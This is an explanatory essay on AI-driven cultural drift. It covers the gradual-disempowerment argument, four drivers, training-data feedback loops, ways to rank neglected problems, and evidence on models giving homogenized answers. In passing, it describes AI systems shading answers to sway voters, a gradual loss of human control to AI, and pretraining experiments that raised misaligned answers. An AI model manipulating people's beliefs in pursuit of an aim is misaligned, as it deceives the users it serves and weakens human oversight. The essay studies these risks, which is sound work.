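# Which drivers of AI-induced cultural drift are neglected, and which can be remedied

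## What pulls culture toward what AI systems favor?

Culture is what people learn from one another, such as recipes, jokes, religious beliefs, ways of writing, and opinions about how to raise a child. For most of history, people made all of it and decided what to repeat. AI systems now do some of both. Large language models, which write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, produce articles, advertisements and replies. AI curators, meaning any AI systems that select or rank content, affect what readers see first. They include search engines, social media feeds, chatbots that answer from sources, and models that judge texts by scoring them.

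Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that in August 2026 about 24% of the web pages open to automated collection contained text that AI had written or edited. Before 2022 the share was close to zero.

One result could be cultural drift, a gradual change in which the beliefs, practices, art and media that spread move away from what people want or benefit from. If a million people take up a chatbot's way of cooking lentils and like it, culture has changed but hasn't drifted in this sense, because nobody is worse off. The worry is about changes that serve people less well and continue because the AI systems that write and choose content favor them.

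### The argument from cultural evolution

*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper for a leading machine learning conference, makes the best-known argument that such drift could become dangerous. It describes "gradual disempowerment", in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small handovers to AI rather than a sudden takeover. People steer these three systems partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems cannot run without human participation. Replacing the participants with AI weakens both kinds of control.

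The cultural part of the argument starts from the theory of cultural evolution. Jan Kulveit's later essay *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* illustrates the theory with Black Forest cake. Bakers vary the recipe, other bakers copy some versions more than others, and the copies stay close enough to the original for differences to last. Those conditions are enough for evolution, but the tastiest version won't necessarily spread the most, since a version may spread because it is easy to remember or looks good in a photograph.

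Human hosts have always limited which ideas could last. A cake recipe would not become popular if it ran to millions of words or killed the cook. Kulveit also gives the example of an 1856 prophecy among the Xhosa people of southern Africa, which promised that their ancestors would return if they killed their cattle and destroyed their grain. They killed about 400,000 cattle, some 40,000 people starved, and the belief died out with the community that had held it. Similarly, a germ that kills its hosts too quickly spreads badly. This dependence on hosts limits how much a successful idea can harm the people who hold it. The protection is weak, though, because it doesn't rule out ideologies that direct their harm at outsiders, and many of those have lasted.

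AI could remove a limit on how much an idea can harm people and still spread. A virus that lives mainly in one species faces little evolutionary pressure to be mild in another that it infects only occasionally. Similarly, if AI systems write, pass on and select most texts, an idea can spread widely without benefiting its human audience, or even leaving them alive. Kulveit considers mass self-destruction less likely than an idea that persuades people to put a lot of money and effort into having AI spread it further.

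One reader of the essay objected that most of the world's ideas do not need Xhosa minds to survive, and yet there are more than nine million Xhosa today. Another added that if an idea can survive without human hosts, that is no reason to expect it to harm them; it may not affect them either way. This seems right. The evolutionary argument explains why a limit on bad culture might disappear, but specific causes are needed to explain what would then push culture in any particular direction.

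### What wins, and how fast

Kulveit and colleagues separate two changes that AI could bring. The first is that different ideas spread, because the systems that copy and choose them have different preferences and limits from people. The second is speed. AI can produce and test variants of a message much faster than human writers can, so even if the selection criteria stay the same, harmful variants may appear before people or institutions have learned to resist them. Slowing things down would help with the second problem but only postpone the first.

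The "Sydney" persona shows a little of both. Sydney was the codename of the chatbot that Microsoft built into Bing in early 2023, and it became famous for its apparent sincerity and odd attitude to humans. According to *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (Milička and Bednářová, 2026), the persona arose more or less by accident, from long, strange instructions and probably imperfect training. Microsoft changed the product within weeks so that users could no longer call Sydney up, but its texts had already spread through social networks, blogs and newspapers, and they then entered the training data of later models. Milička and Bednářová told 12 models from five companies "You are Sydney" and asked for fables about animals. They noticed that the original's habit of repeating nearly identical phrases in series reappeared in a 2025 model that lacked the technical fault which had probably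 caused it.

People first spread the Sydney transcripts because they were strange. After that, the persona could survive without anyone sharing its outlook or even remembering it, as long as the text was somewhere training programs would collect it. It took a few years at most to spread from one company's discarded product into its competitors' models. The example is small, though. The stylistic evidence is a quoted passage with no count to support it, and Sydney appeared in these experiments because researchers asked for it by name.

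### Four drivers

A driver, as the word will be used from here on, is a distinct cause of cultural drift that someone could weaken while leaving the others as they are. Four stand out:

1. *Shared model bias* is a tendency that many AI models have in common, such as a style, a viewpoint or a narrow range of answers. When Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river.
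2. *Commercial ranking for engagement* orders content by clicks, viewing time, replies and similar behavior that platforms can measure. A feed that ranks by likes will spread the cake that photographs well ahead of the cake that tastes better.
3. *Goal-directed influence* is an attempt by an AI system to change people's beliefs or values in pursuit of an aim, whether the system acquired that aim in training or someone gave it one. A chatbot whose operator has told it to help one political party could shade its answers to undecided voters.
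4. *AI curators that prefer AI-made content* pick model-written material over human-written material of equal merit, a tendency that researchers have begun to test by experiment. A shopping assistant comparing two accurate descriptions of the same kettle might recommend the one that a language model wrote.

Each of these mechanisms appears in the literature, but the grouping into four is this comparison's own. It is meant to separate problems that need different remedies.

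They do call for different remedies. A model with no aims can still narrow culture. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) explains that training text already overrepresents dominant languages and ideologies, and that a system built to predict the next word then favors likely continuations over unusual ones. An alignment team, whose job is to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, could prove that a model has no hidden goals without removing the river metaphors.

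Removing bias from language models would not change how feeds rank posts. Even if a model drew evenly on every style and viewpoint, a feed that ranks by clicks would still promote whichever of its posts drew the most clicks. Model bias can also disadvantage human writers on services that don't rank by engagement. If a public broadcaster used a language model to sort submissions, and the model favored machine-written prose, human writers would lose out even though no commercial motive or scheming AI was involved.

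The drivers reinforce one another, however. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) judge in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* that economic incentives, not coordinated intent, account for most of the recent growth in AI-made web text. If they are right, commercial pressure is a large part of why so much text with shared biases exists. Reducing one driver may therefore weaken another somewhat, but plans shouldn't depend on this side benefit.

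### The loop through training data

Language models learn largely from the public web, which now contains a lot of text written by earlier models. This feedback loop can amplify all four drivers.

Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, worked out the mathematics for n-gram models, which predict each word by counting what has followed the few words before it. In every generation a model learns from a body of text and writes a batch of *M* new words, which replaces some or all of the old text. A word that makes up a share *p* of the text has a chance of (1 − *p*)^*M* of being missing from the new batch. For a word that occurs once in a million words, and a batch of a million words, that chance is about 37%. For a word ten times as common it is below 0.01%. On average a rare word's share neither rises nor falls from one generation to the next. But if the new batch replaces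 everything, a word that chance has taken to zero never comes back. (Riis calls this random loss "drift", as geneticists do. Cultural drift is a broader idea.)

The account combines random loss with selection, the filtering that decides which texts enter the public record. If publication passes along whatever the models produce, the text settles into a shallow state in which short-range patterns explain everything and looking further ahead adds nothing. If publication rewards quality, correctness or novelty, deeper structure can survive indefinitely. Riis does not claim that these equations describe modern language models, which are much more complicated than tables of word counts. But the outcome probably still depends on the filter, since the loop alone does not determine where the text ends up.

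Feedback through training data can strengthen each of these drivers. River metaphors published today become examples for later models. Posts that a feed promotes attract replies and copies, which give later models more text of that kind to learn from. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes the same loop for audiences, in which users' choices supply the data for models that then shape their later choices. Curators that favor AI-made text give it more readers and links, and a model that screens training data could let more of that text through.

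The evidence for goal-directed influence is more direct. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained fairly small models (6.9 billion parameters) on different mixtures of text about AI. On one set of questions, extra text about misbehaving AI raised the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 51%, while extra text about well-behaved AI cut it to 9%. The added documents were written to match those questions, so the test was favorable to finding an effect. Still, it shows that web text about AI can change how later AI behaves, for better or worse.

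Training models on model output can cause "model collapse", the loss of rare material. *Technohybridism* (2026) reports that Shumailov and colleagues found such losses in 2024 under indiscriminate training on generated data, but that Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that models can avoid collapse if synthetic text accumulates alongside real text instead of replacing it. Developers who keep their older human-written archives therefore have some protection. However, *Technohybridism* also describes a social loop, in which people pick up machine-made phrasing and pass it on, that can continue without anyone retraining a model.

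Some familiar examples may belong to neither loop. In 2024 Google's AI suggested using glue to keep cheese on pizza, based on an 11-year-old joke. A journalist tried the recipe and wrote about it, and AI systems soon cited the article to support using an eighth of a cup of glue. Kulveit presents this as a training-data effect, but the systems may simply have found the article by live search. In that case, the remedy is to fix the search system.

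### How much of this has happened?

Researchers have measured several factors that could pull culture toward what AI systems favor, but nobody has established that culture is drifting that way.

Even the amount of AI text on the web is uncertain. Chavda (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, reported signs of AI writing on one in ten pages in July 2026, less than half of the estimate by Visokay and colleagues for the following month. Method probably explains much of the gap, since Visokay and colleagues correct for AI text that detection software misses, while Chavda counts only flagged pages. The share is higher among new pages. Dolezal and colleagues put it at roughly 35% of newly published websites by mid-2025, and the Pew Research Center, which published Chavda's figures, found the same percentage among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The share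 of pages also doesn't measure how much AI text people read. On the most central websites, those that other well-connected sites link to, Visokay and colleagues found AI text on only 11.6% of pages, compared with 27.5% on the least central.

Dolezal and colleagues compared monthly samples of web pages from August 2022 to May 2025. In months with more AI text, pages were closer to one another in meaning and more cheerful in tone. AI-made or AI-assisted pages were 33% more similar to one another than other pages were, although similarity was low in both groups. The study found no significant fall in factual accuracy or stylistic variety, even though 83% of the Americans surveyed believed that individual styles were disappearing. Other changes over the same three years could explain the monthly correlations. The correlations also don't show whether readers wanted the lost variety, and without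 knowing that, we can't yet call a narrowing of the web drift in the sense defined above.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further, calling culture the entry point to disempowerment and arguing that the process is already under way because recommendation algorithms have radicalized politics and shifted elections. It cites only one work, from 2014, for that sweeping claim. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, is more cautious and reports disagreement about how serious the problem is.

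The researcher Tom Davidson gives the main reason for doubt in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that cultural evolution loses an old constraint once human labor is no longer needed. But he argues that people will probably still own most of the wealth, and so will decide what culture gets bought, whoever produces it. He expects that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly, while those who choose better will gain status and be copied. Kulveit's essay argues, however, that culture forms the preferences people bring to the market, so buying power is no defense once those preferences have changed, just as a vote would not have stopped the Xhosa from killing their cattle.

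Davidson's correction should work best where the damage is easy to see and trace, as when someone loses their savings to a manipulative chatbot. It should work much less well against a slow loss of variety, because that leaves no individual noticeably worse off and no unaffected group to copy.

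## How can effort on different drivers be compared?

A researcher who spends five years finding out why models keep comparing time to a river can't spend those years on how feeds rank posts. To choose well among the four drivers, the researcher needs to know how much difference one more person would make to each. That depends partly on how serious the problem is, but also on what people have already tried. One more person may make more difference to a smaller problem whose obvious remedies are untried than to a grave one where thousands of capable people have already tried them.

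Charitable funders face the same choice when they compare, say, malaria with prison reform. Some split the question into three factors: how much good solving a problem would do (*scale*), how far extra effort would go toward solving it (*tractability*), and how little effort it already receives (*neglectedness*).

### Where the three factors come from

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed the first version around 2013, according to the entry *ITN framework* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism. In *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* (2014), he used it to choose which American policy causes to fund. He asked how much good a victory would do, how likely one was, and how much of the existing advocacy pushed the same way. He didn't multiply these factors. He thought his team could tell enormously important areas from reasonably important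 and unimportant ones, but could say little with confidence beyond that. So he looked for causes that clearly stood out on one factor and did at least as well as their rivals on the others.

A formal version came from a different question, whether to spend a dollar on research now or a year later. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt (2014) considered a problem that has already received *z* dollars of spending but whose difficulty is still unknown. He assumed that the chance of one more dollar bringing a solution this year is *k*/*z*, where *k* is a constant, so the chance falls as spending grows. If having the solution a year sooner is worth *B*, the dollar's expected benefit is *kB*/*z*. *B* corresponds to scale, 1/*z* to neglectedness and *k* to tractability. Cotton-Barratt hadn't set out to reproduce these three factors, and took the match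 as some evidence that they were sound.

The model can also be used to estimate tractability. If there is a chance *p* of success by the time total spending rises from its current level *z* to *y*, then *k* = *p*/ln(*y*/*z*). For nuclear fusion, Cotton-Barratt guessed a 50% chance of success by the time spending reached 100 times its current total, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and annual spending of $5 billion. A simplified formula that divides by annual spending then gives an expected benefit of about $22 per extra dollar. If fusion needed 10,000 times the current total instead, the logarithm would double, so a hundredfold mistake about difficulty would only halve the benefit, to about $11. A mistake about *p* matters much more. For something like a perpetual motion machine, *p* is practically zero, so extra spending has almost no expected benefit, however neglected the work is.

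80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns the factors into ratios:

- Scale = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- Tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources
- Neglectedness = proportional increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar

When we multiply the three factors, the share of the problem solved and the proportional increase in resources both cancel, leaving the good done per extra person or dollar. 80,000 Hours measures tractability, which it calls "solvability", as the share of the remaining problem that doubling resources would solve. It previously used a looser qualitative score, and *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* explains that the new definition made the mathematics clean but left the scores hard to assign.

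Neglectedness matters in this scheme because one more person adds proportionally more to the effort on a neglected problem. The 11th researcher adds 10%, and the 1,001st adds 0.1%.

### An invented example

Suppose that doubling the $100 million a year spent on problem A would solve 5% of it, while doubling the $1 million a year spent on problem B would solve 1% of it. Where should an extra $1 million go?

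To answer this we need to know what happens between no increase and a full doubling. A common assumption is that every doubling solves the same share of the problem, however much people spend already. If *R* is current spending, Δ*R* the addition and *s* the share that one doubling solves, then

share solved = *s* × log₂(1 + Δ*R*/*R*)

The logarithm to base 2 simply counts doublings, or fractions of one.

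| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Current spending per year | $100 million | $1 million |
| Share solved by a doubling | 5% | 1% |
| Doublings bought by an extra $1 million | log₂(1.01) ≈ 0.014 | log₂(2) = 1 |
| Share solved by an extra $1 million | about 0.07% | 1% |

If solving A and solving B would do equal good, effort on B does about 14 times as much good as effort on A, even though A is five times as tractable. If solving A would do 14 times as much good as solving B, effort on either does about the same amount of good. If solving A would do 100 times as much, effort on A does far more good.

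Simply multiplying the three ratios gives 20 to 1 instead. In that calculation, A gets exactly one hundredth of the effect of a doubling, but under diminishing returns the first dollars of a doubling do more than the last.

B's lead also shrinks as B gets more money. An extra $10 million would solve about 0.7% of A and 3.5% of B, a ratio of 5 to 1. Once B's budget reached $20 million, the next dollar would do as much good in A as in B. According to Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, the large funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) aims for this balance in its global health work, where it tries to move money between causes until the last dollar does the same good in each.

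Even with every input known, B's 14 to 1 lead would be a close call by the standards of 80,000 Hours, which uses this method. It scores each factor on a scale where two points mean a tenfold difference, so B leads by between two and three points. It regards a gap of three points or less as close, and is reasonably confident only at four points or more, a hundredfold difference. It also allows up to four points for personal fit, so someone exceptionally suited to A and badly suited to B should probably work on A.

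### Objections to the method

The formula's intermediate terms cancel, and Arepo (2017) points out in *Against neglectedness* that any other quantity could replace them and still cancel, even the number of dragons in the fictional continent of Westeros. Anyone who knows all three factors can already work out the good done per dollar, so splitting the calculation into factors seems pointless.

But evidence for some factors is much easier to get than for others. We can often count the researchers already working on a problem, even though we can't look up how much good another one would do. We can then estimate separately what twice as many might achieve, and an absurd answer is easier to notice there than inside a single overall guess. Oehlsen treats the factors as substitutes for direct estimates that are too difficult or too prone to error. Direct estimates are better where they exist, as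 with the drugs that protect children from malaria in the rainy season, which cost $5 to $6.50 per child per year in several African countries. We have no comparable figures for cultural drift. Arepo's complaint does count against precise-looking totals, however, because multiplying a guess about tractability by other factors doesn't make it more reliable, and the total may only reflect the opinion of whoever made it.

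Another objection is that returns do not always diminish. According to Arepo, work on some problems achieves almost nothing until the last piece is in place. A half-developed vaccine protects nobody, and a campaign for a new law may change nothing until the law passes. In such cases the first dollar and the last are equally necessary, so there is no reason to prefer the problem with less funding.

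Cotton-Barratt's model answers this well, because it too assumes that the solution arrives all at once. Returns still diminish, since nobody knows in advance how much work the solution will take. If a problem has resisted $100 million of effort, another $1 million is unlikely to solve it, but the same amount might well solve a problem that has received only $1 million. 80,000 Hours adds that people tend to take the best opportunities first, and expects increasing returns to be more common within organizations than across whole problem areas. For cases where returns are constant or increasing, EA Forum describes a version by MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder that replaces neglectedness with "leverage", meaning how existing work affects the value of additional work. Leverage seems the right measure for a campaign that is one vote short.

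The logarithmic formula is least accurate where there is hardly any existing effort. If Problem B received $1,000 a year instead of $1 million, an extra million would count as ten doublings and solve 10% of it, and if it received nothing, the number of doublings would be infinite. In practice, the first people into an empty field spend much of their time getting started. Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, came to this view after finding almost nobody working on the welfare of baitfish or of rodents fed to pet snakes. A newcomer there must build knowledge from scratch, hire people with no experience and persuade donors to care about something they've never heard of, whereas someone who wants to fund suicide hotlines can give money to organizations that already know how to run them.

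Set-up costs can change the example substantially. Suppose $600,000 of B's extra million is spent on finding and training people, leaving only $400,000 for direct work. That solves about 0.49% of B and reduces its lead over A from 14:1 to less than 7:1.

Šimčikas calls this only a minor argument against new causes, because early work also shows whether a cause is promising, and that information may be worth more than the set-up cost. One reader suggested judging a new cause by the size of the investment on offer, since only a large sum can get it past the start-up stage. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* reports, based on a decade of grants, that the first dollars into a truly neglected field can go especially far. But Coefficient Giving has the money to finish what it starts, so its experience may not apply to a lone researcher with a one-year grant. That researcher would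 do better in a new area close to an established one, where methods and colleagues already exist.

Neglect may also be a bad sign, because if other people could see an opportunity and all passed it up, perhaps it isn't a good one. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglect is a good sign only when others neglect a problem for bad reasons. Its example is aging, which causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health. Few institutes try to prevent aging itself, partly because many scientists think this is very hard.

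To judge whether a neglected problem can be solved, it helps to find out why it is neglected. Lead poisoning mostly harms people in poorer countries, who have little influence over rich donors, but their lack of influence is not evidence about whether it can be prevented. A problem may also be neglected because it is new or falls between two academic disciplines. Problems that look hopeless sometimes become solvable later. Coefficient Giving now puts less weight on tractability than it once did, because what looks impossible in a funder's second year may be possible by the fifth. It cites its early support for the American movement to allow more housing, which later won major reforms in New York and California.

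The reason a driver is neglected can count both for and against working on it. A company that profits from a harm has little incentive to fix it, which leaves room for outsiders, but the company also has a reason to resist them.

### Where does one problem end and another begin?

A well-funded problem may still have neglected solutions. Linsefors (2023), in *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, observes that the world spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war, but only a small fraction of that on how to feed people if a war blocks out the sun. Anyone who scored "nuclear war" as a whole would overlook how neglected the food work is. Linsefors concludes that we should ask how neglected each solution is, rather than each problem. Karnofsky had noticed something similar in politics, where a field might have plenty of academic research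 but hardly any think tanks turning it into proposals.

Some of these apparent gaps turn out not to exist. Linsefors also named rainforest protection as a neglected answer to climate change, but a reader replied that almost nothing in climate philanthropy receives more money. Another reader, who worked in biotechnology, described a start-up that had almost no competitors among makers of sensors based on one particular kind of molecule, but a great many among makers of laboratory tests, which were what its customers wanted.

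A third reader rightly answered that a "problem" is only a convenient cluster of solutions, which can be defined at any level from international development down to malaria nets in a single village. Every neglectedness score therefore depends on where the boundaries are drawn. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to rank above broad ones, as malaria does above global health, and that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it. The same issue affects work on cultural drift. 80,000 Hours' *Which global problems do you think are most pressing?* gives research into aligning recommender systems, the software that picks what a feed shows, as an example of a narrow intervention within technical AI safety. This research may look almost entirely neglected when counted by itself, but much less so when counted as part of AI safety.

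The invented example shows how much the comparison can depend on whether we count work that helps only incidentally. Suppose that, besides the $1 million a year that people spend on Problem B deliberately, other groups spend $9 million on work that happens to help with it just as much per dollar. Total effort is then $10 million, and if doubling the total would solve 1% of the problem, an extra million would solve only about 0.14%. Counting the other groups' work therefore cuts B's lead over A from 14 to 1 to less than 2 to 1.

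80,000 Hours avoids this mistake differently. It counts only deliberate effort, then lowers the tractability score where other groups have probably already tried the promising approaches. In the example, doubling the deliberate $1 million raises the total from $10 million to $11 million, which also solves about 0.14% of the problem. Either method works if we apply it consistently, but we go wrong if we count only the people who use our name for the problem and then assume that nobody else has tried the easiest approaches.

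People can make a similar mistake about scale. If B makes up one fiftieth of a larger problem, a campaigner who compares the harm from the whole problem with the budget for B alone makes work on B look 50 times more worthwhile than it is.

A sensible measure of the effort on a driver of cultural drift includes any work that could weaken that driver, however the work is labelled. For example, reducing a bias in a search engine counts even if it is done for purely commercial reasons.

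### What evidence to look for

The four drivers all belong to one broad area, but 80,000 Hours says the same steps can be used to compare projects within an area. The work on lead poisoning is a useful example of the evidence needed.

The first step is to find out who is already working on each driver. Oehlsen did this for lead exposure in poorer countries, naming the main organizations and funders and estimating relevant spending at $10–15 million a year. The estimate left out private investment and basic research into how lead does its damage, because a charitable funder would be unlikely to pay for those. The spending came to about 45 cents for each year of healthy life lost to lead, roughly a hundredth of the figure for malaria or tuberculosis.

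Few people publish budgets for something as loosely defined as a driver of cultural drift, so comparisons may have to rely on counts of researchers, teams or papers. Paper counts are the weakest of these measures, because one group can write a dozen papers, and a field with hundreds may still have nobody trying to get a company to act on them. A claim that no one works on a problem needs a thorough search to support it. Without one, 80,000 Hours assumes that any problem, however obscure, receives at least $1 million a year, because some group has usually taken an interest.

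The second thing to look for is a lever, meaning something a person or institution can change that measurably affects the driver. In Bangladesh, for example, researchers found that traders were using a lead compound to brighten turmeric. The researchers tested samples in markets and pressed suppliers to stop, and the government enforced fines. The share of contaminated samples fell from 47% in 2019 to zero in 2021. Coefficient Giving reports that blood lead levels fell by roughly 30%.

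The blood result is the more valuable of the two, because clean turmeric would have helped little if most of the lead had come from elsewhere. The same distinction applies to remedies for cultural drift. An experiment may show that a new ranking rule changes which posts appear at the top without showing that readers prefer the resulting culture.

The last thing to look for is a precedent, a case where an institution has already adopted a similar remedy outside an experiment. In the case of lead, the government of Georgia had reduced lead in spices through regulation and inspection, and campaigners had worked with Malawi and Pakistan on rules for lead in paint. Georgia is the closer precedent for Bangladesh because it dealt with the same product. The paint rules show only that governments with little money will sometimes act on lead when someone brings them the evidence.

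## Who works on the biases that AI models share, and can those biases be reduced?

Many people study bias in AI, but most of them ask whether models treat some groups worse than others. The river metaphors are an example of a different problem, which is that models give many people the same answer. Either problem can occur without the other. A hiring tool could mark down every application from a woman and still word its rejections in many different ways, and a chatbot could treat all its users fairly and still give them the same three ideas for a wedding speech.

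Biases about groups and politics also vary a lot from model to model. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and Cambria, 2025) tested four models, from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT families. When told to vote as a United Nations delegate on 5,602 real roll calls, the models sided with different countries. Gemini's votes matched those of the United States less well than those of 180 other delegations, whereas the other three models agreed slightly with the American side. But when the models sorted news articles about elections into left, center and right, all four tended to place them too far to the right. The effects of differing biases on readers partly cancel out, but switching chatbots doesn't help with a bias that all the models share.

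### Two research communities

Research on bias against social groups is the older and much larger field, and has had its own annual conference, now called FAccT, since 2018. Even the short introduction to Zhang, Mao and Cambria's paper cites 13 studies of gender, race, disability and stereotypes, and nine more on culture and the dominance of English. Thousands of people have probably published on these subjects, though that is a guess based on the size of the literature.

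Research on the narrowing of style, opinion and ideas is newer and smaller than fairness research. Seven of its main papers, all from between October 2025 and November 2026, have 34 authors in total. Two of the seven, *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), also list about a dozen other methods of training models for variety, nearly all from 2025 or 2026. Assuming four or five people per method, the seven papers and these other methods together account for roughly 90 people. Including people who only measure the problem, or who encounter it while working on something else, probably brings the total to a few hundred, few of them full time. One more full-time researcher would be a noticeable addition to this field, though not to fairness research.

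Some of the support comes from outside the usual AI safety funders. DARPA, the US military's research agency, helped pay for the best-known paper, and Albalak works at Lila Sciences, a company that builds AI for scientific discovery.

### How alike are the answers?

That best-known paper is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, chose 100 of them, and had each of 25 models answer every one 50 times. They then converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored pairs of answers by cosine similarity, which is near 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked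 to advertise some iPhone cases, a Chinese model and an American one both used the phrase "sleek, without compromising".

These figures are less alarming than they sound. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the paper compared them only with scores for pairs of answers to different requests, which are about 0.11. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. A metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief typically score about 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of such different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, but the answers in *Artificial Hivemind* did so two to three times as often, so a shared topic and format don't fully explain the similarity. Jiang and colleagues also collected no human answers for comparison. People have been comparing time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may only have been reproducing what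 people write.

Two later studies do compare models with people. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models with downloadable weights 390 requests in 13 languages. About three volunteers had already answered each request. Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for answers from two different models and 0.657 for answers from two different people. The fair comparison is between different models and different people, and the models' answers were more alike in every language except Basque. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, but cutting all answers to 500 characters barely changed the gap in similarity between one model's answers and those of different people.

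In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for single words instead of using embeddings. When asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time. When told to pick any word in the language, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 20 categories for which psychologists had earlier collected people's first answers, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average, compared with 36% of people's. When asked for a fruit, about 14% of people named an orange, but only 3 of 828 model answers did. Models that avoid the most common answer mostly agree on a substitute. For example, 91% of the condiments they named other than "ketchup" were "mustard".

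The human answers came from a narrow group, American undergraduates around 2004, so a broader sample would probably make the models look even more uniform. One-word answers don't measure style or argument, and the evidence on those is thinner, though Parikh cites a study by Wright and colleagues in which all 27 models tested gave a narrower range of claims than a web search did.

Together, this is good evidence that models from different companies share defaults, and that these defaults are narrower than people's. Someone who consults three chatbots to get varied suggestions gets much less variety than it seems.

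### Why training narrows output

A language model starts as a *base model*, which has only learned to continue text. Developers then turn it into an assistant in several stages. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate example answers. In *preference training*, it learns from judgments about which of two answers is better. Many developers add *reinforcement learning*, which rewards answers that pass some test.

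*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) explains how preference training could narrow output even if everyone did their job well. People tend to like text that feels familiar. Suppose, then, that the score an answer gets is

score = true quality + *α* × log(probability of the answer under the base model)

where *α* measures how much raters favor typical text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues fitted this to 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct, and found an *α* of about 0.6. Raters called the more typical answer more helpful, although it was no more correct.

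Preference training maximizes the score while a penalty of strength *β* keeps the model close to the base model. The result is a model whose probability for each answer is proportional to

(base model's probability)^*γ* × exp(true quality / *β*), with *γ* = 1 + *α*/*β*

Suppose a base model compares time to a river in 50% of its answers, to a thief in 30% and to a weaver in 20%, and that all three comparisons are equally good. If *α* is twice *β*, then *γ* is 3. Cubing the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives 78% for the river, 17% for the thief and 5% for the weaver. A slight preference for familiar answers is enough to favor the river among equally good options, even if nobody thinks it is better.

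The mechanism is convincing, but it probably isn't the main cause. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety of meaning at each training stage of Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers publish every intermediate version. The table shows the change at each stage as a share of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Version | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
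|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Direct-answer model | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7% | 93% |

The reasoning model lost most of its variety while imitating worked answers from only two other models. The direct-answer model started from that narrowed version, regained some variety from a broader set of examples, then lost much of it again in preference training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues' own measurements of Tulu, another open model family, are consistent with this. Variety in its poems fell from 45% to 21% in fine-tuning, then to 11% in preference training.

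Parikh adds that base models already lean toward the popular answers. When three of them ranked the models' half-dozen favorite answers in each category, they put the overall favorite first in 56–68% of categories, compared with the 17% expected by chance. Fine-tuning then makes models give the favorite answer much more often.

Some defaults come from identifiable training data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's tendency to write about lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in the data used to turn it into an assistant. The people who choose example answers may therefore have more influence over such defaults than those who collect preferences.

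### Asking for several answers at once

The easiest remedy to apply is Verbalized Sampling, which needs no training. The user asks for several responses, such as five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, and then picks one at random. The user can also ask only for jokes with a probability below 10%, which pushes the model toward rarer ones. The reasoning is that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, but a model asked for a range of jokes gives the most typical range, which should be close to what the base model learned. For instance, models asked to name an American state kept repeating California and Texas. When one model was asked to list states with probabilities, the probabilities were close to each state's frequency in a large collection of training text.

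In creative writing, this raised measured variety to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its normal level. Human raters also saw more variety. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), their scores rose from 1.83 to 3.01 for pairs of jokes and from 1.90 to 2.39 for pairs of poems. Asking for five jokes without probabilities already reached 2.93, so nearly all the benefit for jokes came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that the probabilities made little difference or made things slightly worse. In the poem ratings, though, the probabilities seem to have helped more, since a plain list scored only 2.07.

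The method requires the model to write five answers for every one the user needs, and it lowered the quality of smaller models' writing. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) reports that the prompt produced single-sentence snippets instead of full stories unless it also specified a length.

For culture, a bigger limitation is that different models may diversify in the same ways. Parikh asked 44 models for an *unusual* fruit. They named 12 different fruits, up from four when asked simply for a fruit, but 44% of the answers were durian and the top three fruits made up 84%. *IDEAFix* (2026) found a similar pattern in product ideas. Better prompts made individual ideas more novel, but ideas from different models remained similar. Schaeffer and colleagues tried several rewordings of the metaphor request, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The most common idea's share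 fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers, but the number of different ideas did not clearly increase.

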